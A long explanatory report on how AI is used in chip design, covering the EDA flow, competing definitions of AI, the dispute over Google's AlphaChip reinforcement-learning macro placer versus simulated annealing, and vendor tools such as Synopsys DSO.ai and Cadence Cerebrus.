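# Is AI already a key part of chip design, and how widely is it used?

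## What does designing a chip involve, and what counts as AI in it?

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon carrying transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and the metal wires that connect them. A flagship chip now has 50 to 200 billion transistors, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), an analysis from the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. That is too many to draw by hand, so engineers describe what the chip should do, and a long chain of programs, called electronic design automation (EDA) software, turns the description into a drawing that a factory can print. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens hold over 85% of the EDA market.

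Chip design was already heavily automated when AI arrived, so the question is what AI has added. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) recounts that technicians in the 1960s and 1970s cut each layer of a chip out of red film with knives. By 1987 Synopsys was selling a program that chose a circuit's logic gates automatically. *VLSI Physical Design* (Kahng et al., 2022), a standard textbook, dates the use of machine learning in layout only from 2020 and notes that every step of the modern flow uses software to optimise something.

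Firms want more automation because transistor counts grow faster than engineers' productivity. Using a measure that dates from the mid-1990s, Kahng and colleagues put growth at about 41% a year for transistors per chip and about 21% a year for transistors designed per person-year.

### From specification to tape-out

A small block of a chip might be a queue that sits between a processor core and the memory and holds up to 64 requests until the memory is ready for them.

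Engineers first write a specification. They decide how many requests the queue holds, how fast its clock runs, and what happens when a request arrives and the queue is full. They also set targets for power, performance and area (PPA), which they will use to judge the finished layout. Software can simulate the alternatives, but these are product decisions, and people make them.

A designer then writes the queue in register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in SystemVerilog. RTL describes what a circuit does in each clock cycle. For example, if a request arrives and the queue is not full, the circuit stores the request and moves the write position forward by one. A checking program flags coding mistakes, much as a compiler does for ordinary software. Designers reuse or license existing blocks where they can, and Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20–30% of the RTL in most large chips is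 custom work.

Functional verification, which checks that the RTL does what the specification requires, runs alongside the design work. For example, a 64-entry queue that accepts a 65th request might overwrite an older one, and nobody would notice until a program crashed. Verification engineers build a simulated environment around the queue and define which requests are legal. Conventional software then generates millions of random legal requests and compares the queue's output with a reference model. Other tools formally prove that a property holds for every possible input, although large, data-heavy circuits exceed their capacity.

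The software cannot supply the list of behaviours worth testing, such as a write that arrives at a full queue while an interrupt is pending. Engineers draw up that list, and the tools report coverage, the share of it that the tests have exercised. Wong and colleagues say that about 90% of test cases finish quickly and that the remaining 10% can take weeks of specially written tests. Once coverage reaches its goal and no serious bug remains open, the team freezes the RTL.

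Verification takes more time than any other part of the project, though estimates of how much differ. Kundojjala and colleagues attribute 65% of design time to verification, 30% to implementation (turning RTL into a layout) and 5% to checking the layout against manufacturing rules, but they do not show how they arrived at these figures. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 participants, puts verification at roughly half of project time. By either estimate, a tool that speeds up only the layout does not speed up most of the work.

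Once the RTL is frozen, a synthesis program translates it into a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and the connections between them. The components are standard cells, small ready-made circuits from a catalogue that the factory provides. Engineers set the clock speed and the limits on area and power, and the program tries thousands of combinations of cells. To meet the clock speed, even the slowest path through the logic must be fast enough. At 5 gigahertz, a signal has 0.2 billionths of a second to get from one register to the next. A separate program then proves that the netlist and the RTL behave identically.

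So far the queue has no physical layout. It stores its data in a memory array, which engineers treat as a macro, a large pre-designed block. Floorplanning means deciding where the macros go and how much room each part of the chip gets. Placement then gives a location to every standard cell, thousands in the queue and millions in a full chip. Engineers decide much of the floorplan, while software does nearly all of the placement.

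A placement program mostly tries to keep wires short, since long wires slow signals down. It quickly estimates the length of each connection by adding the width and height of the smallest rectangle that contains all its pins. It must also avoid congestion, which Lienig's *Global and Detailed Placement* defines as the demand for wiring tracks in a region divided by the supply. If the ratio goes above 1, some wires must detour.

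Routing software then draws the wires, and other software builds the network that carries the clock signal. The first attempt seldom meets every target, so engineers read the reports, move a macro or change a setting, and start again. Kundojjala and colleagues describe dozens of such iterations over two to three months.

Sign-off is the final set of checks on timing, power and compliance with manufacturing rules. The 3-nanometre generation has more than 25,000 such rules. Software runs the checks, and engineers decide how to fix the failures. When the layout passes, the team sends it to the factory, a step called tape-out.

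Wong and colleagues estimate that the first chips come back in 8 to 12 weeks. If they work well enough to go into production without a second manufacturing attempt, the team has achieved first-silicon success. Otherwise, Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a second attempt costs $50–100 million for the most advanced chips and delays the product by 6 to 12 months. Because of these risks, a layout has to pass the same sign-off checks whether a person or a trained model proposed it.

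### Optimisation that learns nothing

Much of this software is easy to mistake for AI. A good example is simulated annealing, which Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983) introduced in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* and applied to the placement and wiring of computer circuits. The name comes from metalworking, where slow cooling lets a metal settle into an orderly crystal.

The method starts from an arbitrary placement and makes a random change, such as swapping two cells. If the wires get shorter, it keeps the change. If they get longer, it may still keep the change, with a probability of

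e^(−Δcost / T)

where Δcost is the amount by which the result got worse and T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. Suppose a swap makes the cost 10 units worse. At a temperature of 10 the program accepts it about 37% of the time; at a temperature of 2, less than 1% of the time. Accepting some bad moves early lets the search climb out of arrangements that are better than their neighbours but far from the best.

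The program is not trained on examples and keeps nothing when it finishes, so it treats its thousandth chip exactly as it treated its first. A machine-learning system, by contrast, adjusts its parameters using data, so experience with earlier layouts, or earlier attempts at the same one, changes what it does next. This report uses that difference to separate AI from older automation. The distinction leaves some awkward cases, but it is much more useful than asking whether a program seems intelligent.

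The TimberWolf layout package popularised annealing in the mid-1980s, according to *The placement algorithm in TimberWolf*. Annealing is slow, and Lienig limits its use today to small problems with complicated constraints and to reprogrammable chips. Modern placers are mostly analytic. They express total wire length as a function of the cells' coordinates, minimise it numerically, and spread out the cells that overlap. Lienig cites one that did the main placement of 2.1 million cells in 20 minutes on a single processor thread. Like annealing, analytic placers learn nothing from earlier chips. Any AI tool for layout has to beat programs like these, so comparing it with a person arranging cells by hand would tell us very little.

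### Four things that people call AI

Some AI tools predict the results of later design steps. An engineer would normally run the router and wait to find out whether a placement of the queue leaves room for its wires. A model trained on many earlier placements and the congestion that followed can estimate this almost at once, so the team can drop a bad placement before routing it. Chen, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation*, describe models of this kind for timing, power and routability. They also warn that models often fail on designs or manufacturing processes unlike those in their training data. A bad prediction wastes time, but it does not by itself cause a fault in the chip, because the router and the sign-off tools must still run.

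Learned search produces the design choice itself. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that lead to higher scores. It might place macros one at a time, receive a score for the layout, and gradually favour the moves that led to good scores. Google's AlphaChip is the best-known system of this kind, and engineers still argue about how well it works.

Design-space optimisation leaves placement to ordinary tools and searches over their settings, such as how tightly to pack the cells. Kundojjala and colleagues report that Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus both automate hundreds of design iterations. Such a search counts as learning if it uses the results of earlier runs to choose better settings, but not if it tries settings at random.

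Language models, the technology behind chatbots, write or explain code. An engineer could paste in the specification of the queue and ask for RTL, or paste in an error log and ask what went wrong. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026) explains that these models suit the early steps better than the late ones because specifications, RTL and test code are all text, while a layout is geometry, which is hard to express as a sequence of words. In layout work, the models mostly write scripts for the tools and interpret the tools' reports.

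A design agent is a language model that runs the tools itself. Given the specification of the queue, it would write the RTL, start the simulator, read the failed test, change the code and try again, without an engineer copying text between the model and the tools. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such agents from earlier language-model tools that only gave advice. It surveys 115 published systems: 1 from 2023, 25 from 2024, 46 from 2025 and 43 from the first eight months of 2026. These counts show rapid growth in research but provide little evidence of how many chip companies use agents on real products.

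### How the definition changes the answer

These uses differ greatly in how much they do, but they all count as a yes when a survey asks "do you use AI?" Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) partly avoids this problem by distinguishing between an assistant that writes a script, a test system that adjusts itself to coverage results, and a workflow that plans and carries out several tasks.

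A wider definition of AI can include software that learns nothing. Chen and colleagues include in their list of AI efforts a group of placement methods that run on deep-learning software and graphics processors. These methods use the software and hardware that train neural networks because they can find the minimum of a complicated function very quickly. Here the function is wire length plus penalties for things like overlap, and no trained model need be involved. Researchers have good reasons to discuss such work together with machine learning, but anyone counting users of AI has to be more careful, because if numerical optimisation counts as AI, then practically every modern chip was designed with AI.

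An adoption figure for AI in chip design means little unless we know what was counted as AI. Suppose that, of 100 chip projects, all use an optimising placer, 50 use a tool that contains a trained model, and 10 let an agent run their tools. The share using AI could accurately be reported as 100%, 50% or 10%, depending on the definition. A company that sells the tools has an obvious reason to prefer the definition that gives 100%.

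### Three tests for a "key part"

"Key" can mean at least three things, so even a careful count of users would not settle whether AI is a key part of chip design.

One test is breadth, meaning how many projects use AI at all. This is the easiest test to measure, since a survey can measure it directly, and also the easiest to pass. Siemens EDA reports that 82.8% of its survey participants use AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% call it broadly integrated.

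Another is depth, the share of the design work that AI does. The natural unit is engineers' hours, and they have to be counted across the whole project. A tool that halves the time for one task saves only 1% of the project's hours if that task took 2% of them.

The last is dependence, or what a team would lose if it had to replace AI with the best conventional tools. The loss could be a later tape-out, a hotter or larger chip, or a need for more engineers. Teams depend heavily on logic synthesis, for example, because they could not choose billions of gates by hand. Dependence can also be high where depth is low. By Kundojjala and colleagues' figures, checking the layout against manufacturing rules takes only 5% of design time, but factories require it and no advanced chip goes ahead without it.

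A hypothetical project shows how much the results of the tests can differ. Forty engineers spend 100,000 hours over about a year and a half designing a networking chip. Ten of them use a language model to write scripts and explain error messages, which saves 1,000 hours. The layout team uses a congestion predictor, which saves another 500 hours by avoiding some unnecessary routing runs. The rest of the work is done with conventional tools.

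A survey would count this project as using AI, perhaps under both language models and prediction. But AI has taken over about 1.5% of the work. If the company banned it, the engineers would have to work 1,500 more hours, or about one working week each. The chip might reach the factory a week late, and the layout would have to pass the same sign-off checks. I expect the engineers would miss AI, but it is hard to call it a key part of the design.

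## Does reinforcement learning place chip blocks better than older methods?

AlphaChip is a Google program that uses reinforcement learning (RL) to decide where a chip's macros go. In the most thorough public test so far, simulated annealing matched or beat AlphaChip on most measures, and on one processor design AlphaChip used about 24 times as much computing. Google reports that AlphaChip beat human engineers and commercial tools on Google's own chips, but outsiders cannot repeat that comparison.

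### How AlphaChip places a block

Google's researchers first described the method in a preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020). A large chip has dozens of blocks, and AlphaChip lays out one block at a time. The blocks in the preprint came from Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and each held up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells.

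The program first divides the block's area into a grid, which had about 30 rows and 30 columns in the preprint's experiments. The centre of each macro must sit at the centre of a grid cell, so each macro has at most about 900 possible positions.

Millions of standard cells are too many to place from scratch on every attempt. Conventional software therefore groups cells that share many wires into a few thousand clusters, and AlphaChip treats each cluster as a single object when scoring a placement.

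The program places the macros next, largest first, so that the big ones have room. For each macro, a neural network takes the netlist, the positions chosen so far and the macro's size, and gives every grid cell a probability. The program rules out cells where the macro would overlap another one or fill the area too densely, and chooses among the rest.

After the program places the last macro, an older method roughly places the clusters. It treats wires as springs that pull connected objects together, and it pushes overlapping objects apart. The program scores the layout only after this step. Training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely, and the next attempt begins with an empty grid.

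AlphaChip receives a reward only after its last move, so on a block with 133 macros it has to learn from one score for all 133 decisions. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) links this lack of intermediate rewards to AlphaChip's low sample efficiency, meaning it needs a great many attempts to learn.

After training, software shifts each macro to the nearest legal position, and a commercial tool places the individual standard cells. AlphaChip therefore places a few hundred objects, and conventional programs handle the rest of the layout.

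Unlike annealing, AlphaChip uses pre-training, in which its network trains on earlier blocks before it starts on the new one. In the version published in *Nature*, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* by Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), the network trained on 20 blocks for 48 hours, then on the new block for up to six hours, a step called fine-tuning. In Google's tests, a network trained from scratch for 24 hours still did worse than a pre-trained one fine-tuned for 12 hours. If that advantage holds up, AlphaChip should improve with every chip a company designs, which annealing cannot do.

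Mirhoseini and colleagues also stress that 1,000 objects can be arranged on 1,000 grid cells in more than 10^2,500 ways, compared with about 10^360 positions in the board game Go. There are too many layouts to check them all, but that does not favour RL in particular, because annealing searches the same space.

### What the score measures

The real test of a layout is the PPA that commercial tools report after finishing it. That can take more than a day, and RL needs hundreds of thousands of examples. AlphaChip therefore trains on a quick substitute called the proxy cost. In the public tests discussed below, the formula is

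proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Wirelength is a scaled sum of the rectangle estimates that placement programs commonly use. Density measures how tightly the layout packs its components. Congestion estimates how heavily the wires would load the most crowded tenth of the grid. Lower is better on all three, and the program's reward is the negative of the proxy cost.

One AlphaChip layout of Ariane, an open-source processor, had a wirelength of 0.102, a density of 0.518 and a congestion of 0.973. Its proxy cost was

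0.102 + 0.5 × 0.518 + 0.5 × 0.973 = 0.848

Density and congestion make up 88% of that total, so a program can lower its score a lot by spreading components out, even if the wires get no shorter. Researchers also choose the weights, and the *Nature* paper set both to 0.01, different weights from later tests, so the scores are not comparable.

### Five years of dispute

In the 2020 preprint, Google's researchers gave annealing the same inputs and cost function as AlphaChip. They ran it 128 times per block with different settings and kept the best result. Annealing took 18 hours, compared with six for AlphaChip, and still produced 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion on average. They also compared AlphaChip with RePlAce, an academic analytic placer, and judged three of RePlAce's five layouts unusable because of poor timing or congestion.

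The *Nature* paper followed in June 2021 and claimed that AlphaChip's layouts were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The paper's results were more mixed, especially on timing. Engineers measure timing by slack, the time to spare when a signal reaches its destination. Negative slack means the signal is late, and total negative slack adds up the lateness across the block. AlphaChip beat the human engineers on the worst path in all five blocks, but its total negative slack was worse than theirs in three.

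Google released code in January 2022. In slides on the dispute, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, complained that the release lacked the *Nature* data and the annealing program Google had used for comparison.

A separate group at Google wrote *Stronger Baselines*, a manuscript that became public in March 2022 after Google had declined to publish it. *Stronger Baselines* claimed that properly implemented annealing beat AlphaChip. According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), an internal committee found that the manuscript's experiments did not support its conclusions, and AlphaChip's team sent the committee scripts that produced much better RL results than the manuscript reported. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, so this is one side's account.

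The San Diego group published its own test at the International Symposium on Physical Design in 2023 and again found that annealing and human experts did better than reinforcement learning. The paper was invited, and the symposium does not peer-review invited papers.

In June 2023 Igor Markov, a placement researcher, posted a critique based on the *Nature* paper, *Stronger Baselines* and the San Diego results, without running new experiments. Goldie and colleagues say he accused the *Nature* authors of cherry-picking, misreporting and probable leakage of test data into training. They deny all of it and say he offered no evidence. They also object that he did not disclose co-writing *Stronger Baselines* or working for Synopsys, which sells competing tools.

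*Nature* attached an editor's note to the paper in September 2023 and began a second round of review. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor who wrote that little needed correcting. The outcome is strong evidence against the accusation of misconduct, but it does not show whether a better annealing program would outperform reinforcement learning.

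Markov's critique appeared in a peer-reviewed magazine, *Communications of the ACM*, in November 2024, and the AlphaChip authors replied the same month. Most of their reply concerns the San Diego test. They object that the group skipped pre-training, used far too little computing power, stopped training while more of it would still have helped, and chose old manufacturing processes.

### How the retest answered the objections

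The San Diego group then redid the work and posted the result online as *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). A peer-reviewed journal accepted a heavily revised version in December 2025.

The researchers laid out three open-source designs, Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPool Group (324), each in 45-, 12- and 7-nanometre technologies, for a total of nine cases. After each method had placed the macros, the same commercial tools finished the layout, including the routing, and reported its power, performance and area (PPA).

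They also improved the annealing. Their program runs 80 searches in parallel and pauses nine times to copy the eight best layouts over all the others. It lowers the proxy cost by up to 26% compared with their 2023 version, while using a quarter as many processor threads. This copying method dates from 1994, so the annealing that AlphaChip was compared with in 2020 could have been stronger.

Pre-training was the most serious omission in 2023. Goldie and colleagues compared leaving it out to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, by a version that had never been trained on a game. Google published a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks in August 2024, and Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned it on every design. By my reading of their results, pre-training helped a lot on the two larger designs, lowering proxy cost by 8–15% where both the pre-trained network and one trained from scratch converged.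 On Ariane, however, training from scratch took about as long as fine-tuning the pre-trained network, whereas Google had reported 48 hours from scratch and six with pre-training.

The networks that the group pre-trained itself on variants of Ariane did worse than Google's. On MemPool Group, training converged with three or four practice variants but not with five or seven. An outside company copying Google's method might have the same problems.

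The remaining difference is that Google pre-trains its network on earlier TPU blocks and then places new TPU blocks, while Cheng and colleagues used a network pre-trained on TPU blocks to place processors from other designers. I expect pre-training to help more in Google's case, but only Google has the data to show it.

The 2023 test used 26 collectors, the programs that generate practice layouts, and eight graphics processors, while the *Nature* work used 512 collectors and 16 graphics processors. The retest used 256 collectors and eight graphics processors. Cheng and colleagues defend both numbers by citing an earlier paper in which Google's own engineers recommended an eight-processor setup and found that extra collectors mainly save time. Cheng's team allowed more hours for its runs because the smaller setup made them slower than Google's.

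To help AlphaChip converge, they doubled the number of training rounds from 200 to 400 and restarted failed runs at least twice. Even so, with the same machine, design and random seed, one run converged and another did not. Their annealing program produces the same result every time under those conditions.

The objection to testing on old processes was that AlphaChip's team works at 7 nanometres and below, where wiring problems differ. Cheng and colleagues added ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, and converted the one 7-nanometre test case that Google had made public. But no factory uses ASAP7, and Google's test case lacks the timing data for a full comparison of power, performance and area.

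Cheng and colleagues list no remaining gap for any of these objections. That seems too generous, since the retest used half the collectors and half the graphics processors, and only three of its nine cases were at 7 nanometres. Still, these gaps are far smaller than those in 2023. The group also got a lower proxy cost from AlphaChip on Google's public test case than Google's published run did (0.761 against 0.787), which is good evidence that it was running the program properly.

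### Results in the nine cases

Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases. A version of AlphaChip had the lowest in the other three, all layouts of MemPool Group, the largest design. Annealing also produced shorter final wiring than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven cases.

The methods differed much more in how much computing they used. On BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, Cheng and colleagues count 21,507 CPU-hours for pre-trained AlphaChip and 896 for annealing, treating one graphics processor as ten ordinary processors. At the cloud prices they quote, AlphaChip would cost roughly $2,100 and annealing $36. A chip company could easily afford either for one block, but engineers repeat the layout many times as a design changes, and AlphaChip took 64 hours, compared with 11 for annealing.

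Google says it has used AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500 macros, so the group also built a test of that size from four copies of Google's 7-nanometre Ariane. Annealing produced wires 12% shorter than AlphaChip's and took 10 hours, compared with 189 for AlphaChip. Pre-training did help here, because AlphaChip could not learn this layout without it.

AlphaChip did better on timing. Cheng and colleagues write that it had better total negative slack than annealing in six of the nine cases, although their results table seems to show five. Neither count is very reliable, because each case compares one layout per method and slack varies a lot from run to run. On Ariane at 7 nanometres, for example, AlphaChip's −105 nanoseconds beat annealing's −141. But when the group ran annealing there with ten random seeds, the results ranged from −37 to −141 and averaged −94, so the comparison had happened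 to use annealing's worst run.

Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases with the larger designs. A commercial placer from Cadence, which positions macros and standard cells together, produced shorter wires than pre-trained AlphaChip in all nine cases and finished within two hours. Goldie and colleagues had objected that such a comparison uses software released years after AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran the placer's 2019 version on Ariane at 7 nanometres. It produced wires 13% shorter than AlphaChip's, but its total slack was somewhat worse.

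### Why a good score can mean a bad layout

The six layouts of BlackParrot at 45 nanometres show a deeper problem. The table lists them from best to worst proxy cost. Slack closer to zero is better.

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length (m) | Power (W) | Total negative slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4.51 | −3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4.57 | −1,487 |
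| Cadence's placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4.43 | −356 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4.82 | −1,203 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4.49 | −868 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4.47 | −322 |

The human layout has the worst proxy cost and the best timing, while annealing has the best proxy cost and the worst timing. Both have a proxy wirelength of 0.054, so their proxy costs differ only because of density and congestion. The human layout is packed more tightly, which the formula penalised heavily, but the router still completed it without breaking any manufacturing rules.

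This is only one case, but Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they finished 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane at 7 nanometres, all with good proxy costs. Their correlations imply that the layout with the lower proxy cost in a pair had shorter final wiring about 70% of the time, but better total slack only about 55% of the time, little better than chance.

Goldie and colleagues answered an earlier version of this criticism by arguing that a weak link between proxy and goal is normal in machine learning, since language models become useful by training on the noisy task of guessing the next word. They also point out that looking only at layouts with good scores leaves out most of the range. The second point is fair, because the proxy may well separate terrible layouts from decent ones. But the proxy helps least in choosing among decent layouts, which is what a team does when it picks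 a final one.

Other AI placement methods have the same problem. *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, reports a test of six AI placement methods on 20 circuits. The final power, performance and area (PPA) results were unsatisfactory, and the intermediate scores that such research relies on often did not match them.

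Annealing's six wins on proxy cost show that it can minimise this formula with less compute and that RL has no special advantage in searching the space, but they don't show that annealing makes better chips. On BlackParrot, the human and Cadence's placer got the best timing, though neither was minimising the proxy. Better search may matter less than a better definition of a good layout. The method in the 2026 paper on expert-level placement follows this idea by learning its reward from experts' layouts.

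But proxy cost is still a popular target. A 2026 contest sponsored by the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the start-up Partcl ranked entries by their average proxy cost on a set of IBM circuits. The winning entry scored 0.9507, according to the team's own account, *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*, by naveenvenkat. Cheng and colleagues had dropped those circuits from their retest because the technology behind them was too old. The contest measured how well entrants could minimise proxy cost within a time limit, not whether their layouts would make better chips.

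### What the retest left out

Google no longer recommends the exact version of AlphaChip that Cheng and colleagues tested. The *Nature* method uses the spring-like procedure to place the standard-cell clusters. Goldie and colleagues now advise replacing that procedure with DREAMPlace, an analytic placer that runs on graphics processors, because it gives better results. Placing the clusters more accurately should also give the network a more accurate score to learn from.

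Cheng and colleagues left this combination out of the paper because they wanted to test the claims in *Nature*, and they regard DREAMPlace as already known to work well. One reviewer asked for the experiment, and the team ran it on three designs. The reviewers later advised against including it, so the results are only in the project's online repository. Leaving it out is reasonable for a paper about a 2021 claim, but an engineer choosing a tool today would want to know how the current version performs.

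The paper also leaves out later RL placers. Cheng and colleagues note that most of these placers' inventors report results only on old contest circuits and give no PPA after routing. The paper also omits AutoDMP, an Nvidia placer that builds on DREAMPlace, because it came out after the *Nature* paper. The retest therefore covers only one RL method, and a newer one might do better.

There is no known reply from the AlphaChip team to the revised study. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published work in which outsiders had reproduced the *Nature* results. Goldie and colleagues say a second team at Google reproduced them before the code came out.

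### Google's evidence from its own chips

Google's best evidence is an internal comparison from May 2020, which Goldie and colleagues describe. The engineer responsible for each of 20 TPU blocks blindly ranked layouts from AlphaChip, human experts and two leading commercial placers, judging final quality rather than proxy cost. A panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and the other 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts did.

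If the tools had been equally good, a split as lopsided as 13 to 4 would happen about one time in 20, and 15 to 1 about one time in 2,000. So luck is an unlikely explanation, at least for the second result. But Google has not released the blocks or the layouts, and says its software licences forbid a public comparison with the commercial tools. We also do not know how much effort went into tuning those tools. The comparison did not include the stronger annealing program, which did not yet exist.

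This result and the San Diego one could both be true. AlphaChip may do better than older methods on TPU blocks, after training on such blocks, but worse on unfamiliar processors. It would then be valuable to Google but much less useful to a company with few earlier designs to train it on.

Google has also used AlphaChip in products. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e, which taped out in August 2020; 15 in TPU v5p, a year later; and 25 in Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, in October 2022. Google adopted another 7 in Axion, its general-purpose data-centre processor, in March 2024. According to Google figures reported in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, the wires in AlphaChip's layouts for TPU v5e were 3.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts.

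The main example outside Google is the chip designer MediaTek. Google DeepMind's 2024 blog post *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* includes a statement that MediaTek has extended the technique "in combination with the industry's best practices". This is evidence that another large company finds the approach useful, but it does not show how much of the benefit comes from RL, how many blocks are involved or what MediaTek compared the technique with.

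These deployments do show that the layouts were good enough for real chips, and that the TPU team chose them when it could have used its own engineers' work. I find it hard to believe Markov's suggestion that Google might be using inferior layouts to support its research paper, since TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project. Goldie and colleagues say that it took a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the metrics. The rise from 10 blocks to 25 also suggests that the team was satisfied with the results.

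But deployment doesn't show that AlphaChip was the best method available. If a team tries it on every block and keeps only the layouts that beat the human ones, the blocks that ship will show an advantage even if AlphaChip does worse than people on most blocks. The 3.2% figure compares AlphaChip with people, and an annealing program or a newer commercial placer might have saved as much wire with less computing. The counts also don't show how much of the work AlphaChip did. Macro placement is one step in laying out a block, and Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology* notes that Google and MediaTek use it for a limited set of blocks while people still do most of the work.

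A fair test would run pre-trained AlphaChip, the improved annealing program and current commercial placers several times each on the same recent TPU blocks, and compare the finished layouts. Only Google could do this today. Even if licences still kept the commercial results secret, Google could publish the comparison with annealing, because the annealing code is public.

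## How do commercial tools use machine learning in layout?

A company without Google's archive of past designs can buy machine learning from the firms that already supply its layout software. Synopsys launched DSO.ai in early 2020, and Cadence followed with Cerebrus in July 2021. Both products learn which settings to give conventional programs, which still produce the layout. The vendors and their customers typically report 3–9% less power or 10–14% more speed on a single block, but there is no known independent check of those figures. Nvidia has published fuller evidence about two of its own tools, one that lays out standard cells and one that designs adders.

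### Searching for good settings

A modern layout tool offers more than 10,000 combinations of commands and options, according to *A Mixed Open-Source and Proprietary EDA Commons for Education and Prototyping* (Kahng, 2022). If an engineer varies only ten settings, such as how tightly to pack the cells or how much effort to spend on the clock wires, and considers three values for each, there are 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. At one day per run, trying them all would take 162 years on one machine and more than five years on 30.

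Varying one setting at a time would take the engineer only 21 runs, but it can miss the best combination because settings interact. For example, tight packing may shorten the wires if router effort is high but make the block unroutable if it is low.

DSO.ai and Cerebrus use RL to search more selectively. The engineer supplies the design, the PPA goals and the settings the program may change. With Cerebrus, the goals can also include wire length or the distribution of the power grid, according to AnandTech's *Cadence Cerebrus to Enable Chip Design with ML*. The program launches a batch of runs with different settings and uses the results to choose settings for the next. If most of the good runs packed the cells loosely, most of the next batch will too, with a few exceptions in case the early results were misleading.

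*DSO.ai* (Verma, 2024), a set of Synopsys slides, describes each run of the tool as a series of decisions. For example, the tool might start from a netlist, choose options for the placement stage, and receive a reward based on the resulting congestion. AlphaChip, by contrast, gets no reward until it has placed every macro. Because DSO.ai gets feedback earlier, it can stop a bad run, change its settings partway through, or fork it into several runs.

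In the example above, suppose the engineer starts 30 runs and 20 of them look hopeless after eight hours. Stopping those 20 frees 320 machine-hours, enough for 13 more full runs. The risk is that one of the 20 would have recovered and given the best result.

The program also reuses results from earlier searches. In Verma's scheme, the first search on a design is a "cold start", but when engineers revise the RTL, the next search begins from the earlier results. For a new design, the program favours settings that worked on similar ones. Cadence likewise says that customers can carry Cerebrus's learned model from one project to another. Google claims the same advantage for pre-training, and the commercial tools probably share its weakness, since settings that suit one processor may not suit a very different block. Neither vendor's slides compare a search that used earlier designs with one that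 did not.

### Steering a tool instead of drawing the layout

AlphaChip positions macros itself, whereas DSO.ai and Cerebrus use a conventional tool for that. In one Cerebrus example, Cadence's ordinary placer positioned the macros for a 12-nanometre processor core that a customer wanted to reach 2 gigahertz. *Improving Chip Design Performance and Productivity Using Machine Learning* (Hanchate, 2022), a set of Cadence slides, reports that 50 experiments raised the core's speed by 200 megahertz and cut leakage, the power that transistors waste while idle, by 17%.

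This approach avoids much of the trouble with AlphaChip's proxy cost, because the program can score a finished run using the timing and power figures from the real tools. It is also fairly safe, because the search can fall back on the engineer's usual settings if they are among those tried. However, each attempt takes hours, so the program has only dozens or hundreds of attempts to learn from. It is also limited to layouts that the underlying tool could produce under some setting.

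Igor Markov, an AlphaChip critic who has worked for Synopsys, is much more hopeful about this kind of high-level control. He told Tom's Hardware that deciding whether a run is bound to fail, or whether to restart a whole flow, could be very valuable once the underlying tools are decent (*AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*).

It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from learning. In Cadence's most detailed example, Cerebrus ran 30 jobs in parallel for 10 days on a 5-nanometre mobile processor. Hanchate reports 14% more speed, 7% less leakage and 3% less total power than the baseline. He contrasts one engineer's 10 days with "many months" of work by many engineers, but he does not say how well tuned the baseline was.

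Layout results vary from run to run, so the best of a few hundred runs will usually beat a single good one even if the program learns nothing. A fair test would give a random search the same 30 machines for the same 10 days. Neither Verma nor Hanchate reports such a test. It matters to anyone who wants to credit the gain to AI, though a customer may not care, because machine time is often cheaper than engineers' time.

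### What customers report

Three results come with a customer's name attached, although all of them reach the public through the vendor.

| Customer | Tool | Reported gain | Compared with | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Foundry | Cerebrus | Over 8% less power on some critical blocks | Many months of manual work | A Samsung vice-president, quoted by Hanchate |
| Renesas | Cerebrus | Over 10% more performance | Not stated | A Renesas director, quoted by Hanchate |
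| Intel (Xeon server processor) | DSO.ai | 5% less total power | Not stated | Verma, citing customers' presentations |

None of the three gives the size of the block. Verma also lists a 3% power saving on an unnamed 5-nanometre chip for high-performance computing, and an earlier project in which one engineer cut the total power of 10 blocks by 9%.

The advertised figures are much higher. Synopsys claims up to 25% lower total power in a 2023 announcement carried by Semiconductor Digest, and TechSpot reports that Cadence has indicated performance gains of up to 60% on specific blocks. These are best-case figures, and the vendors do not publish averages.

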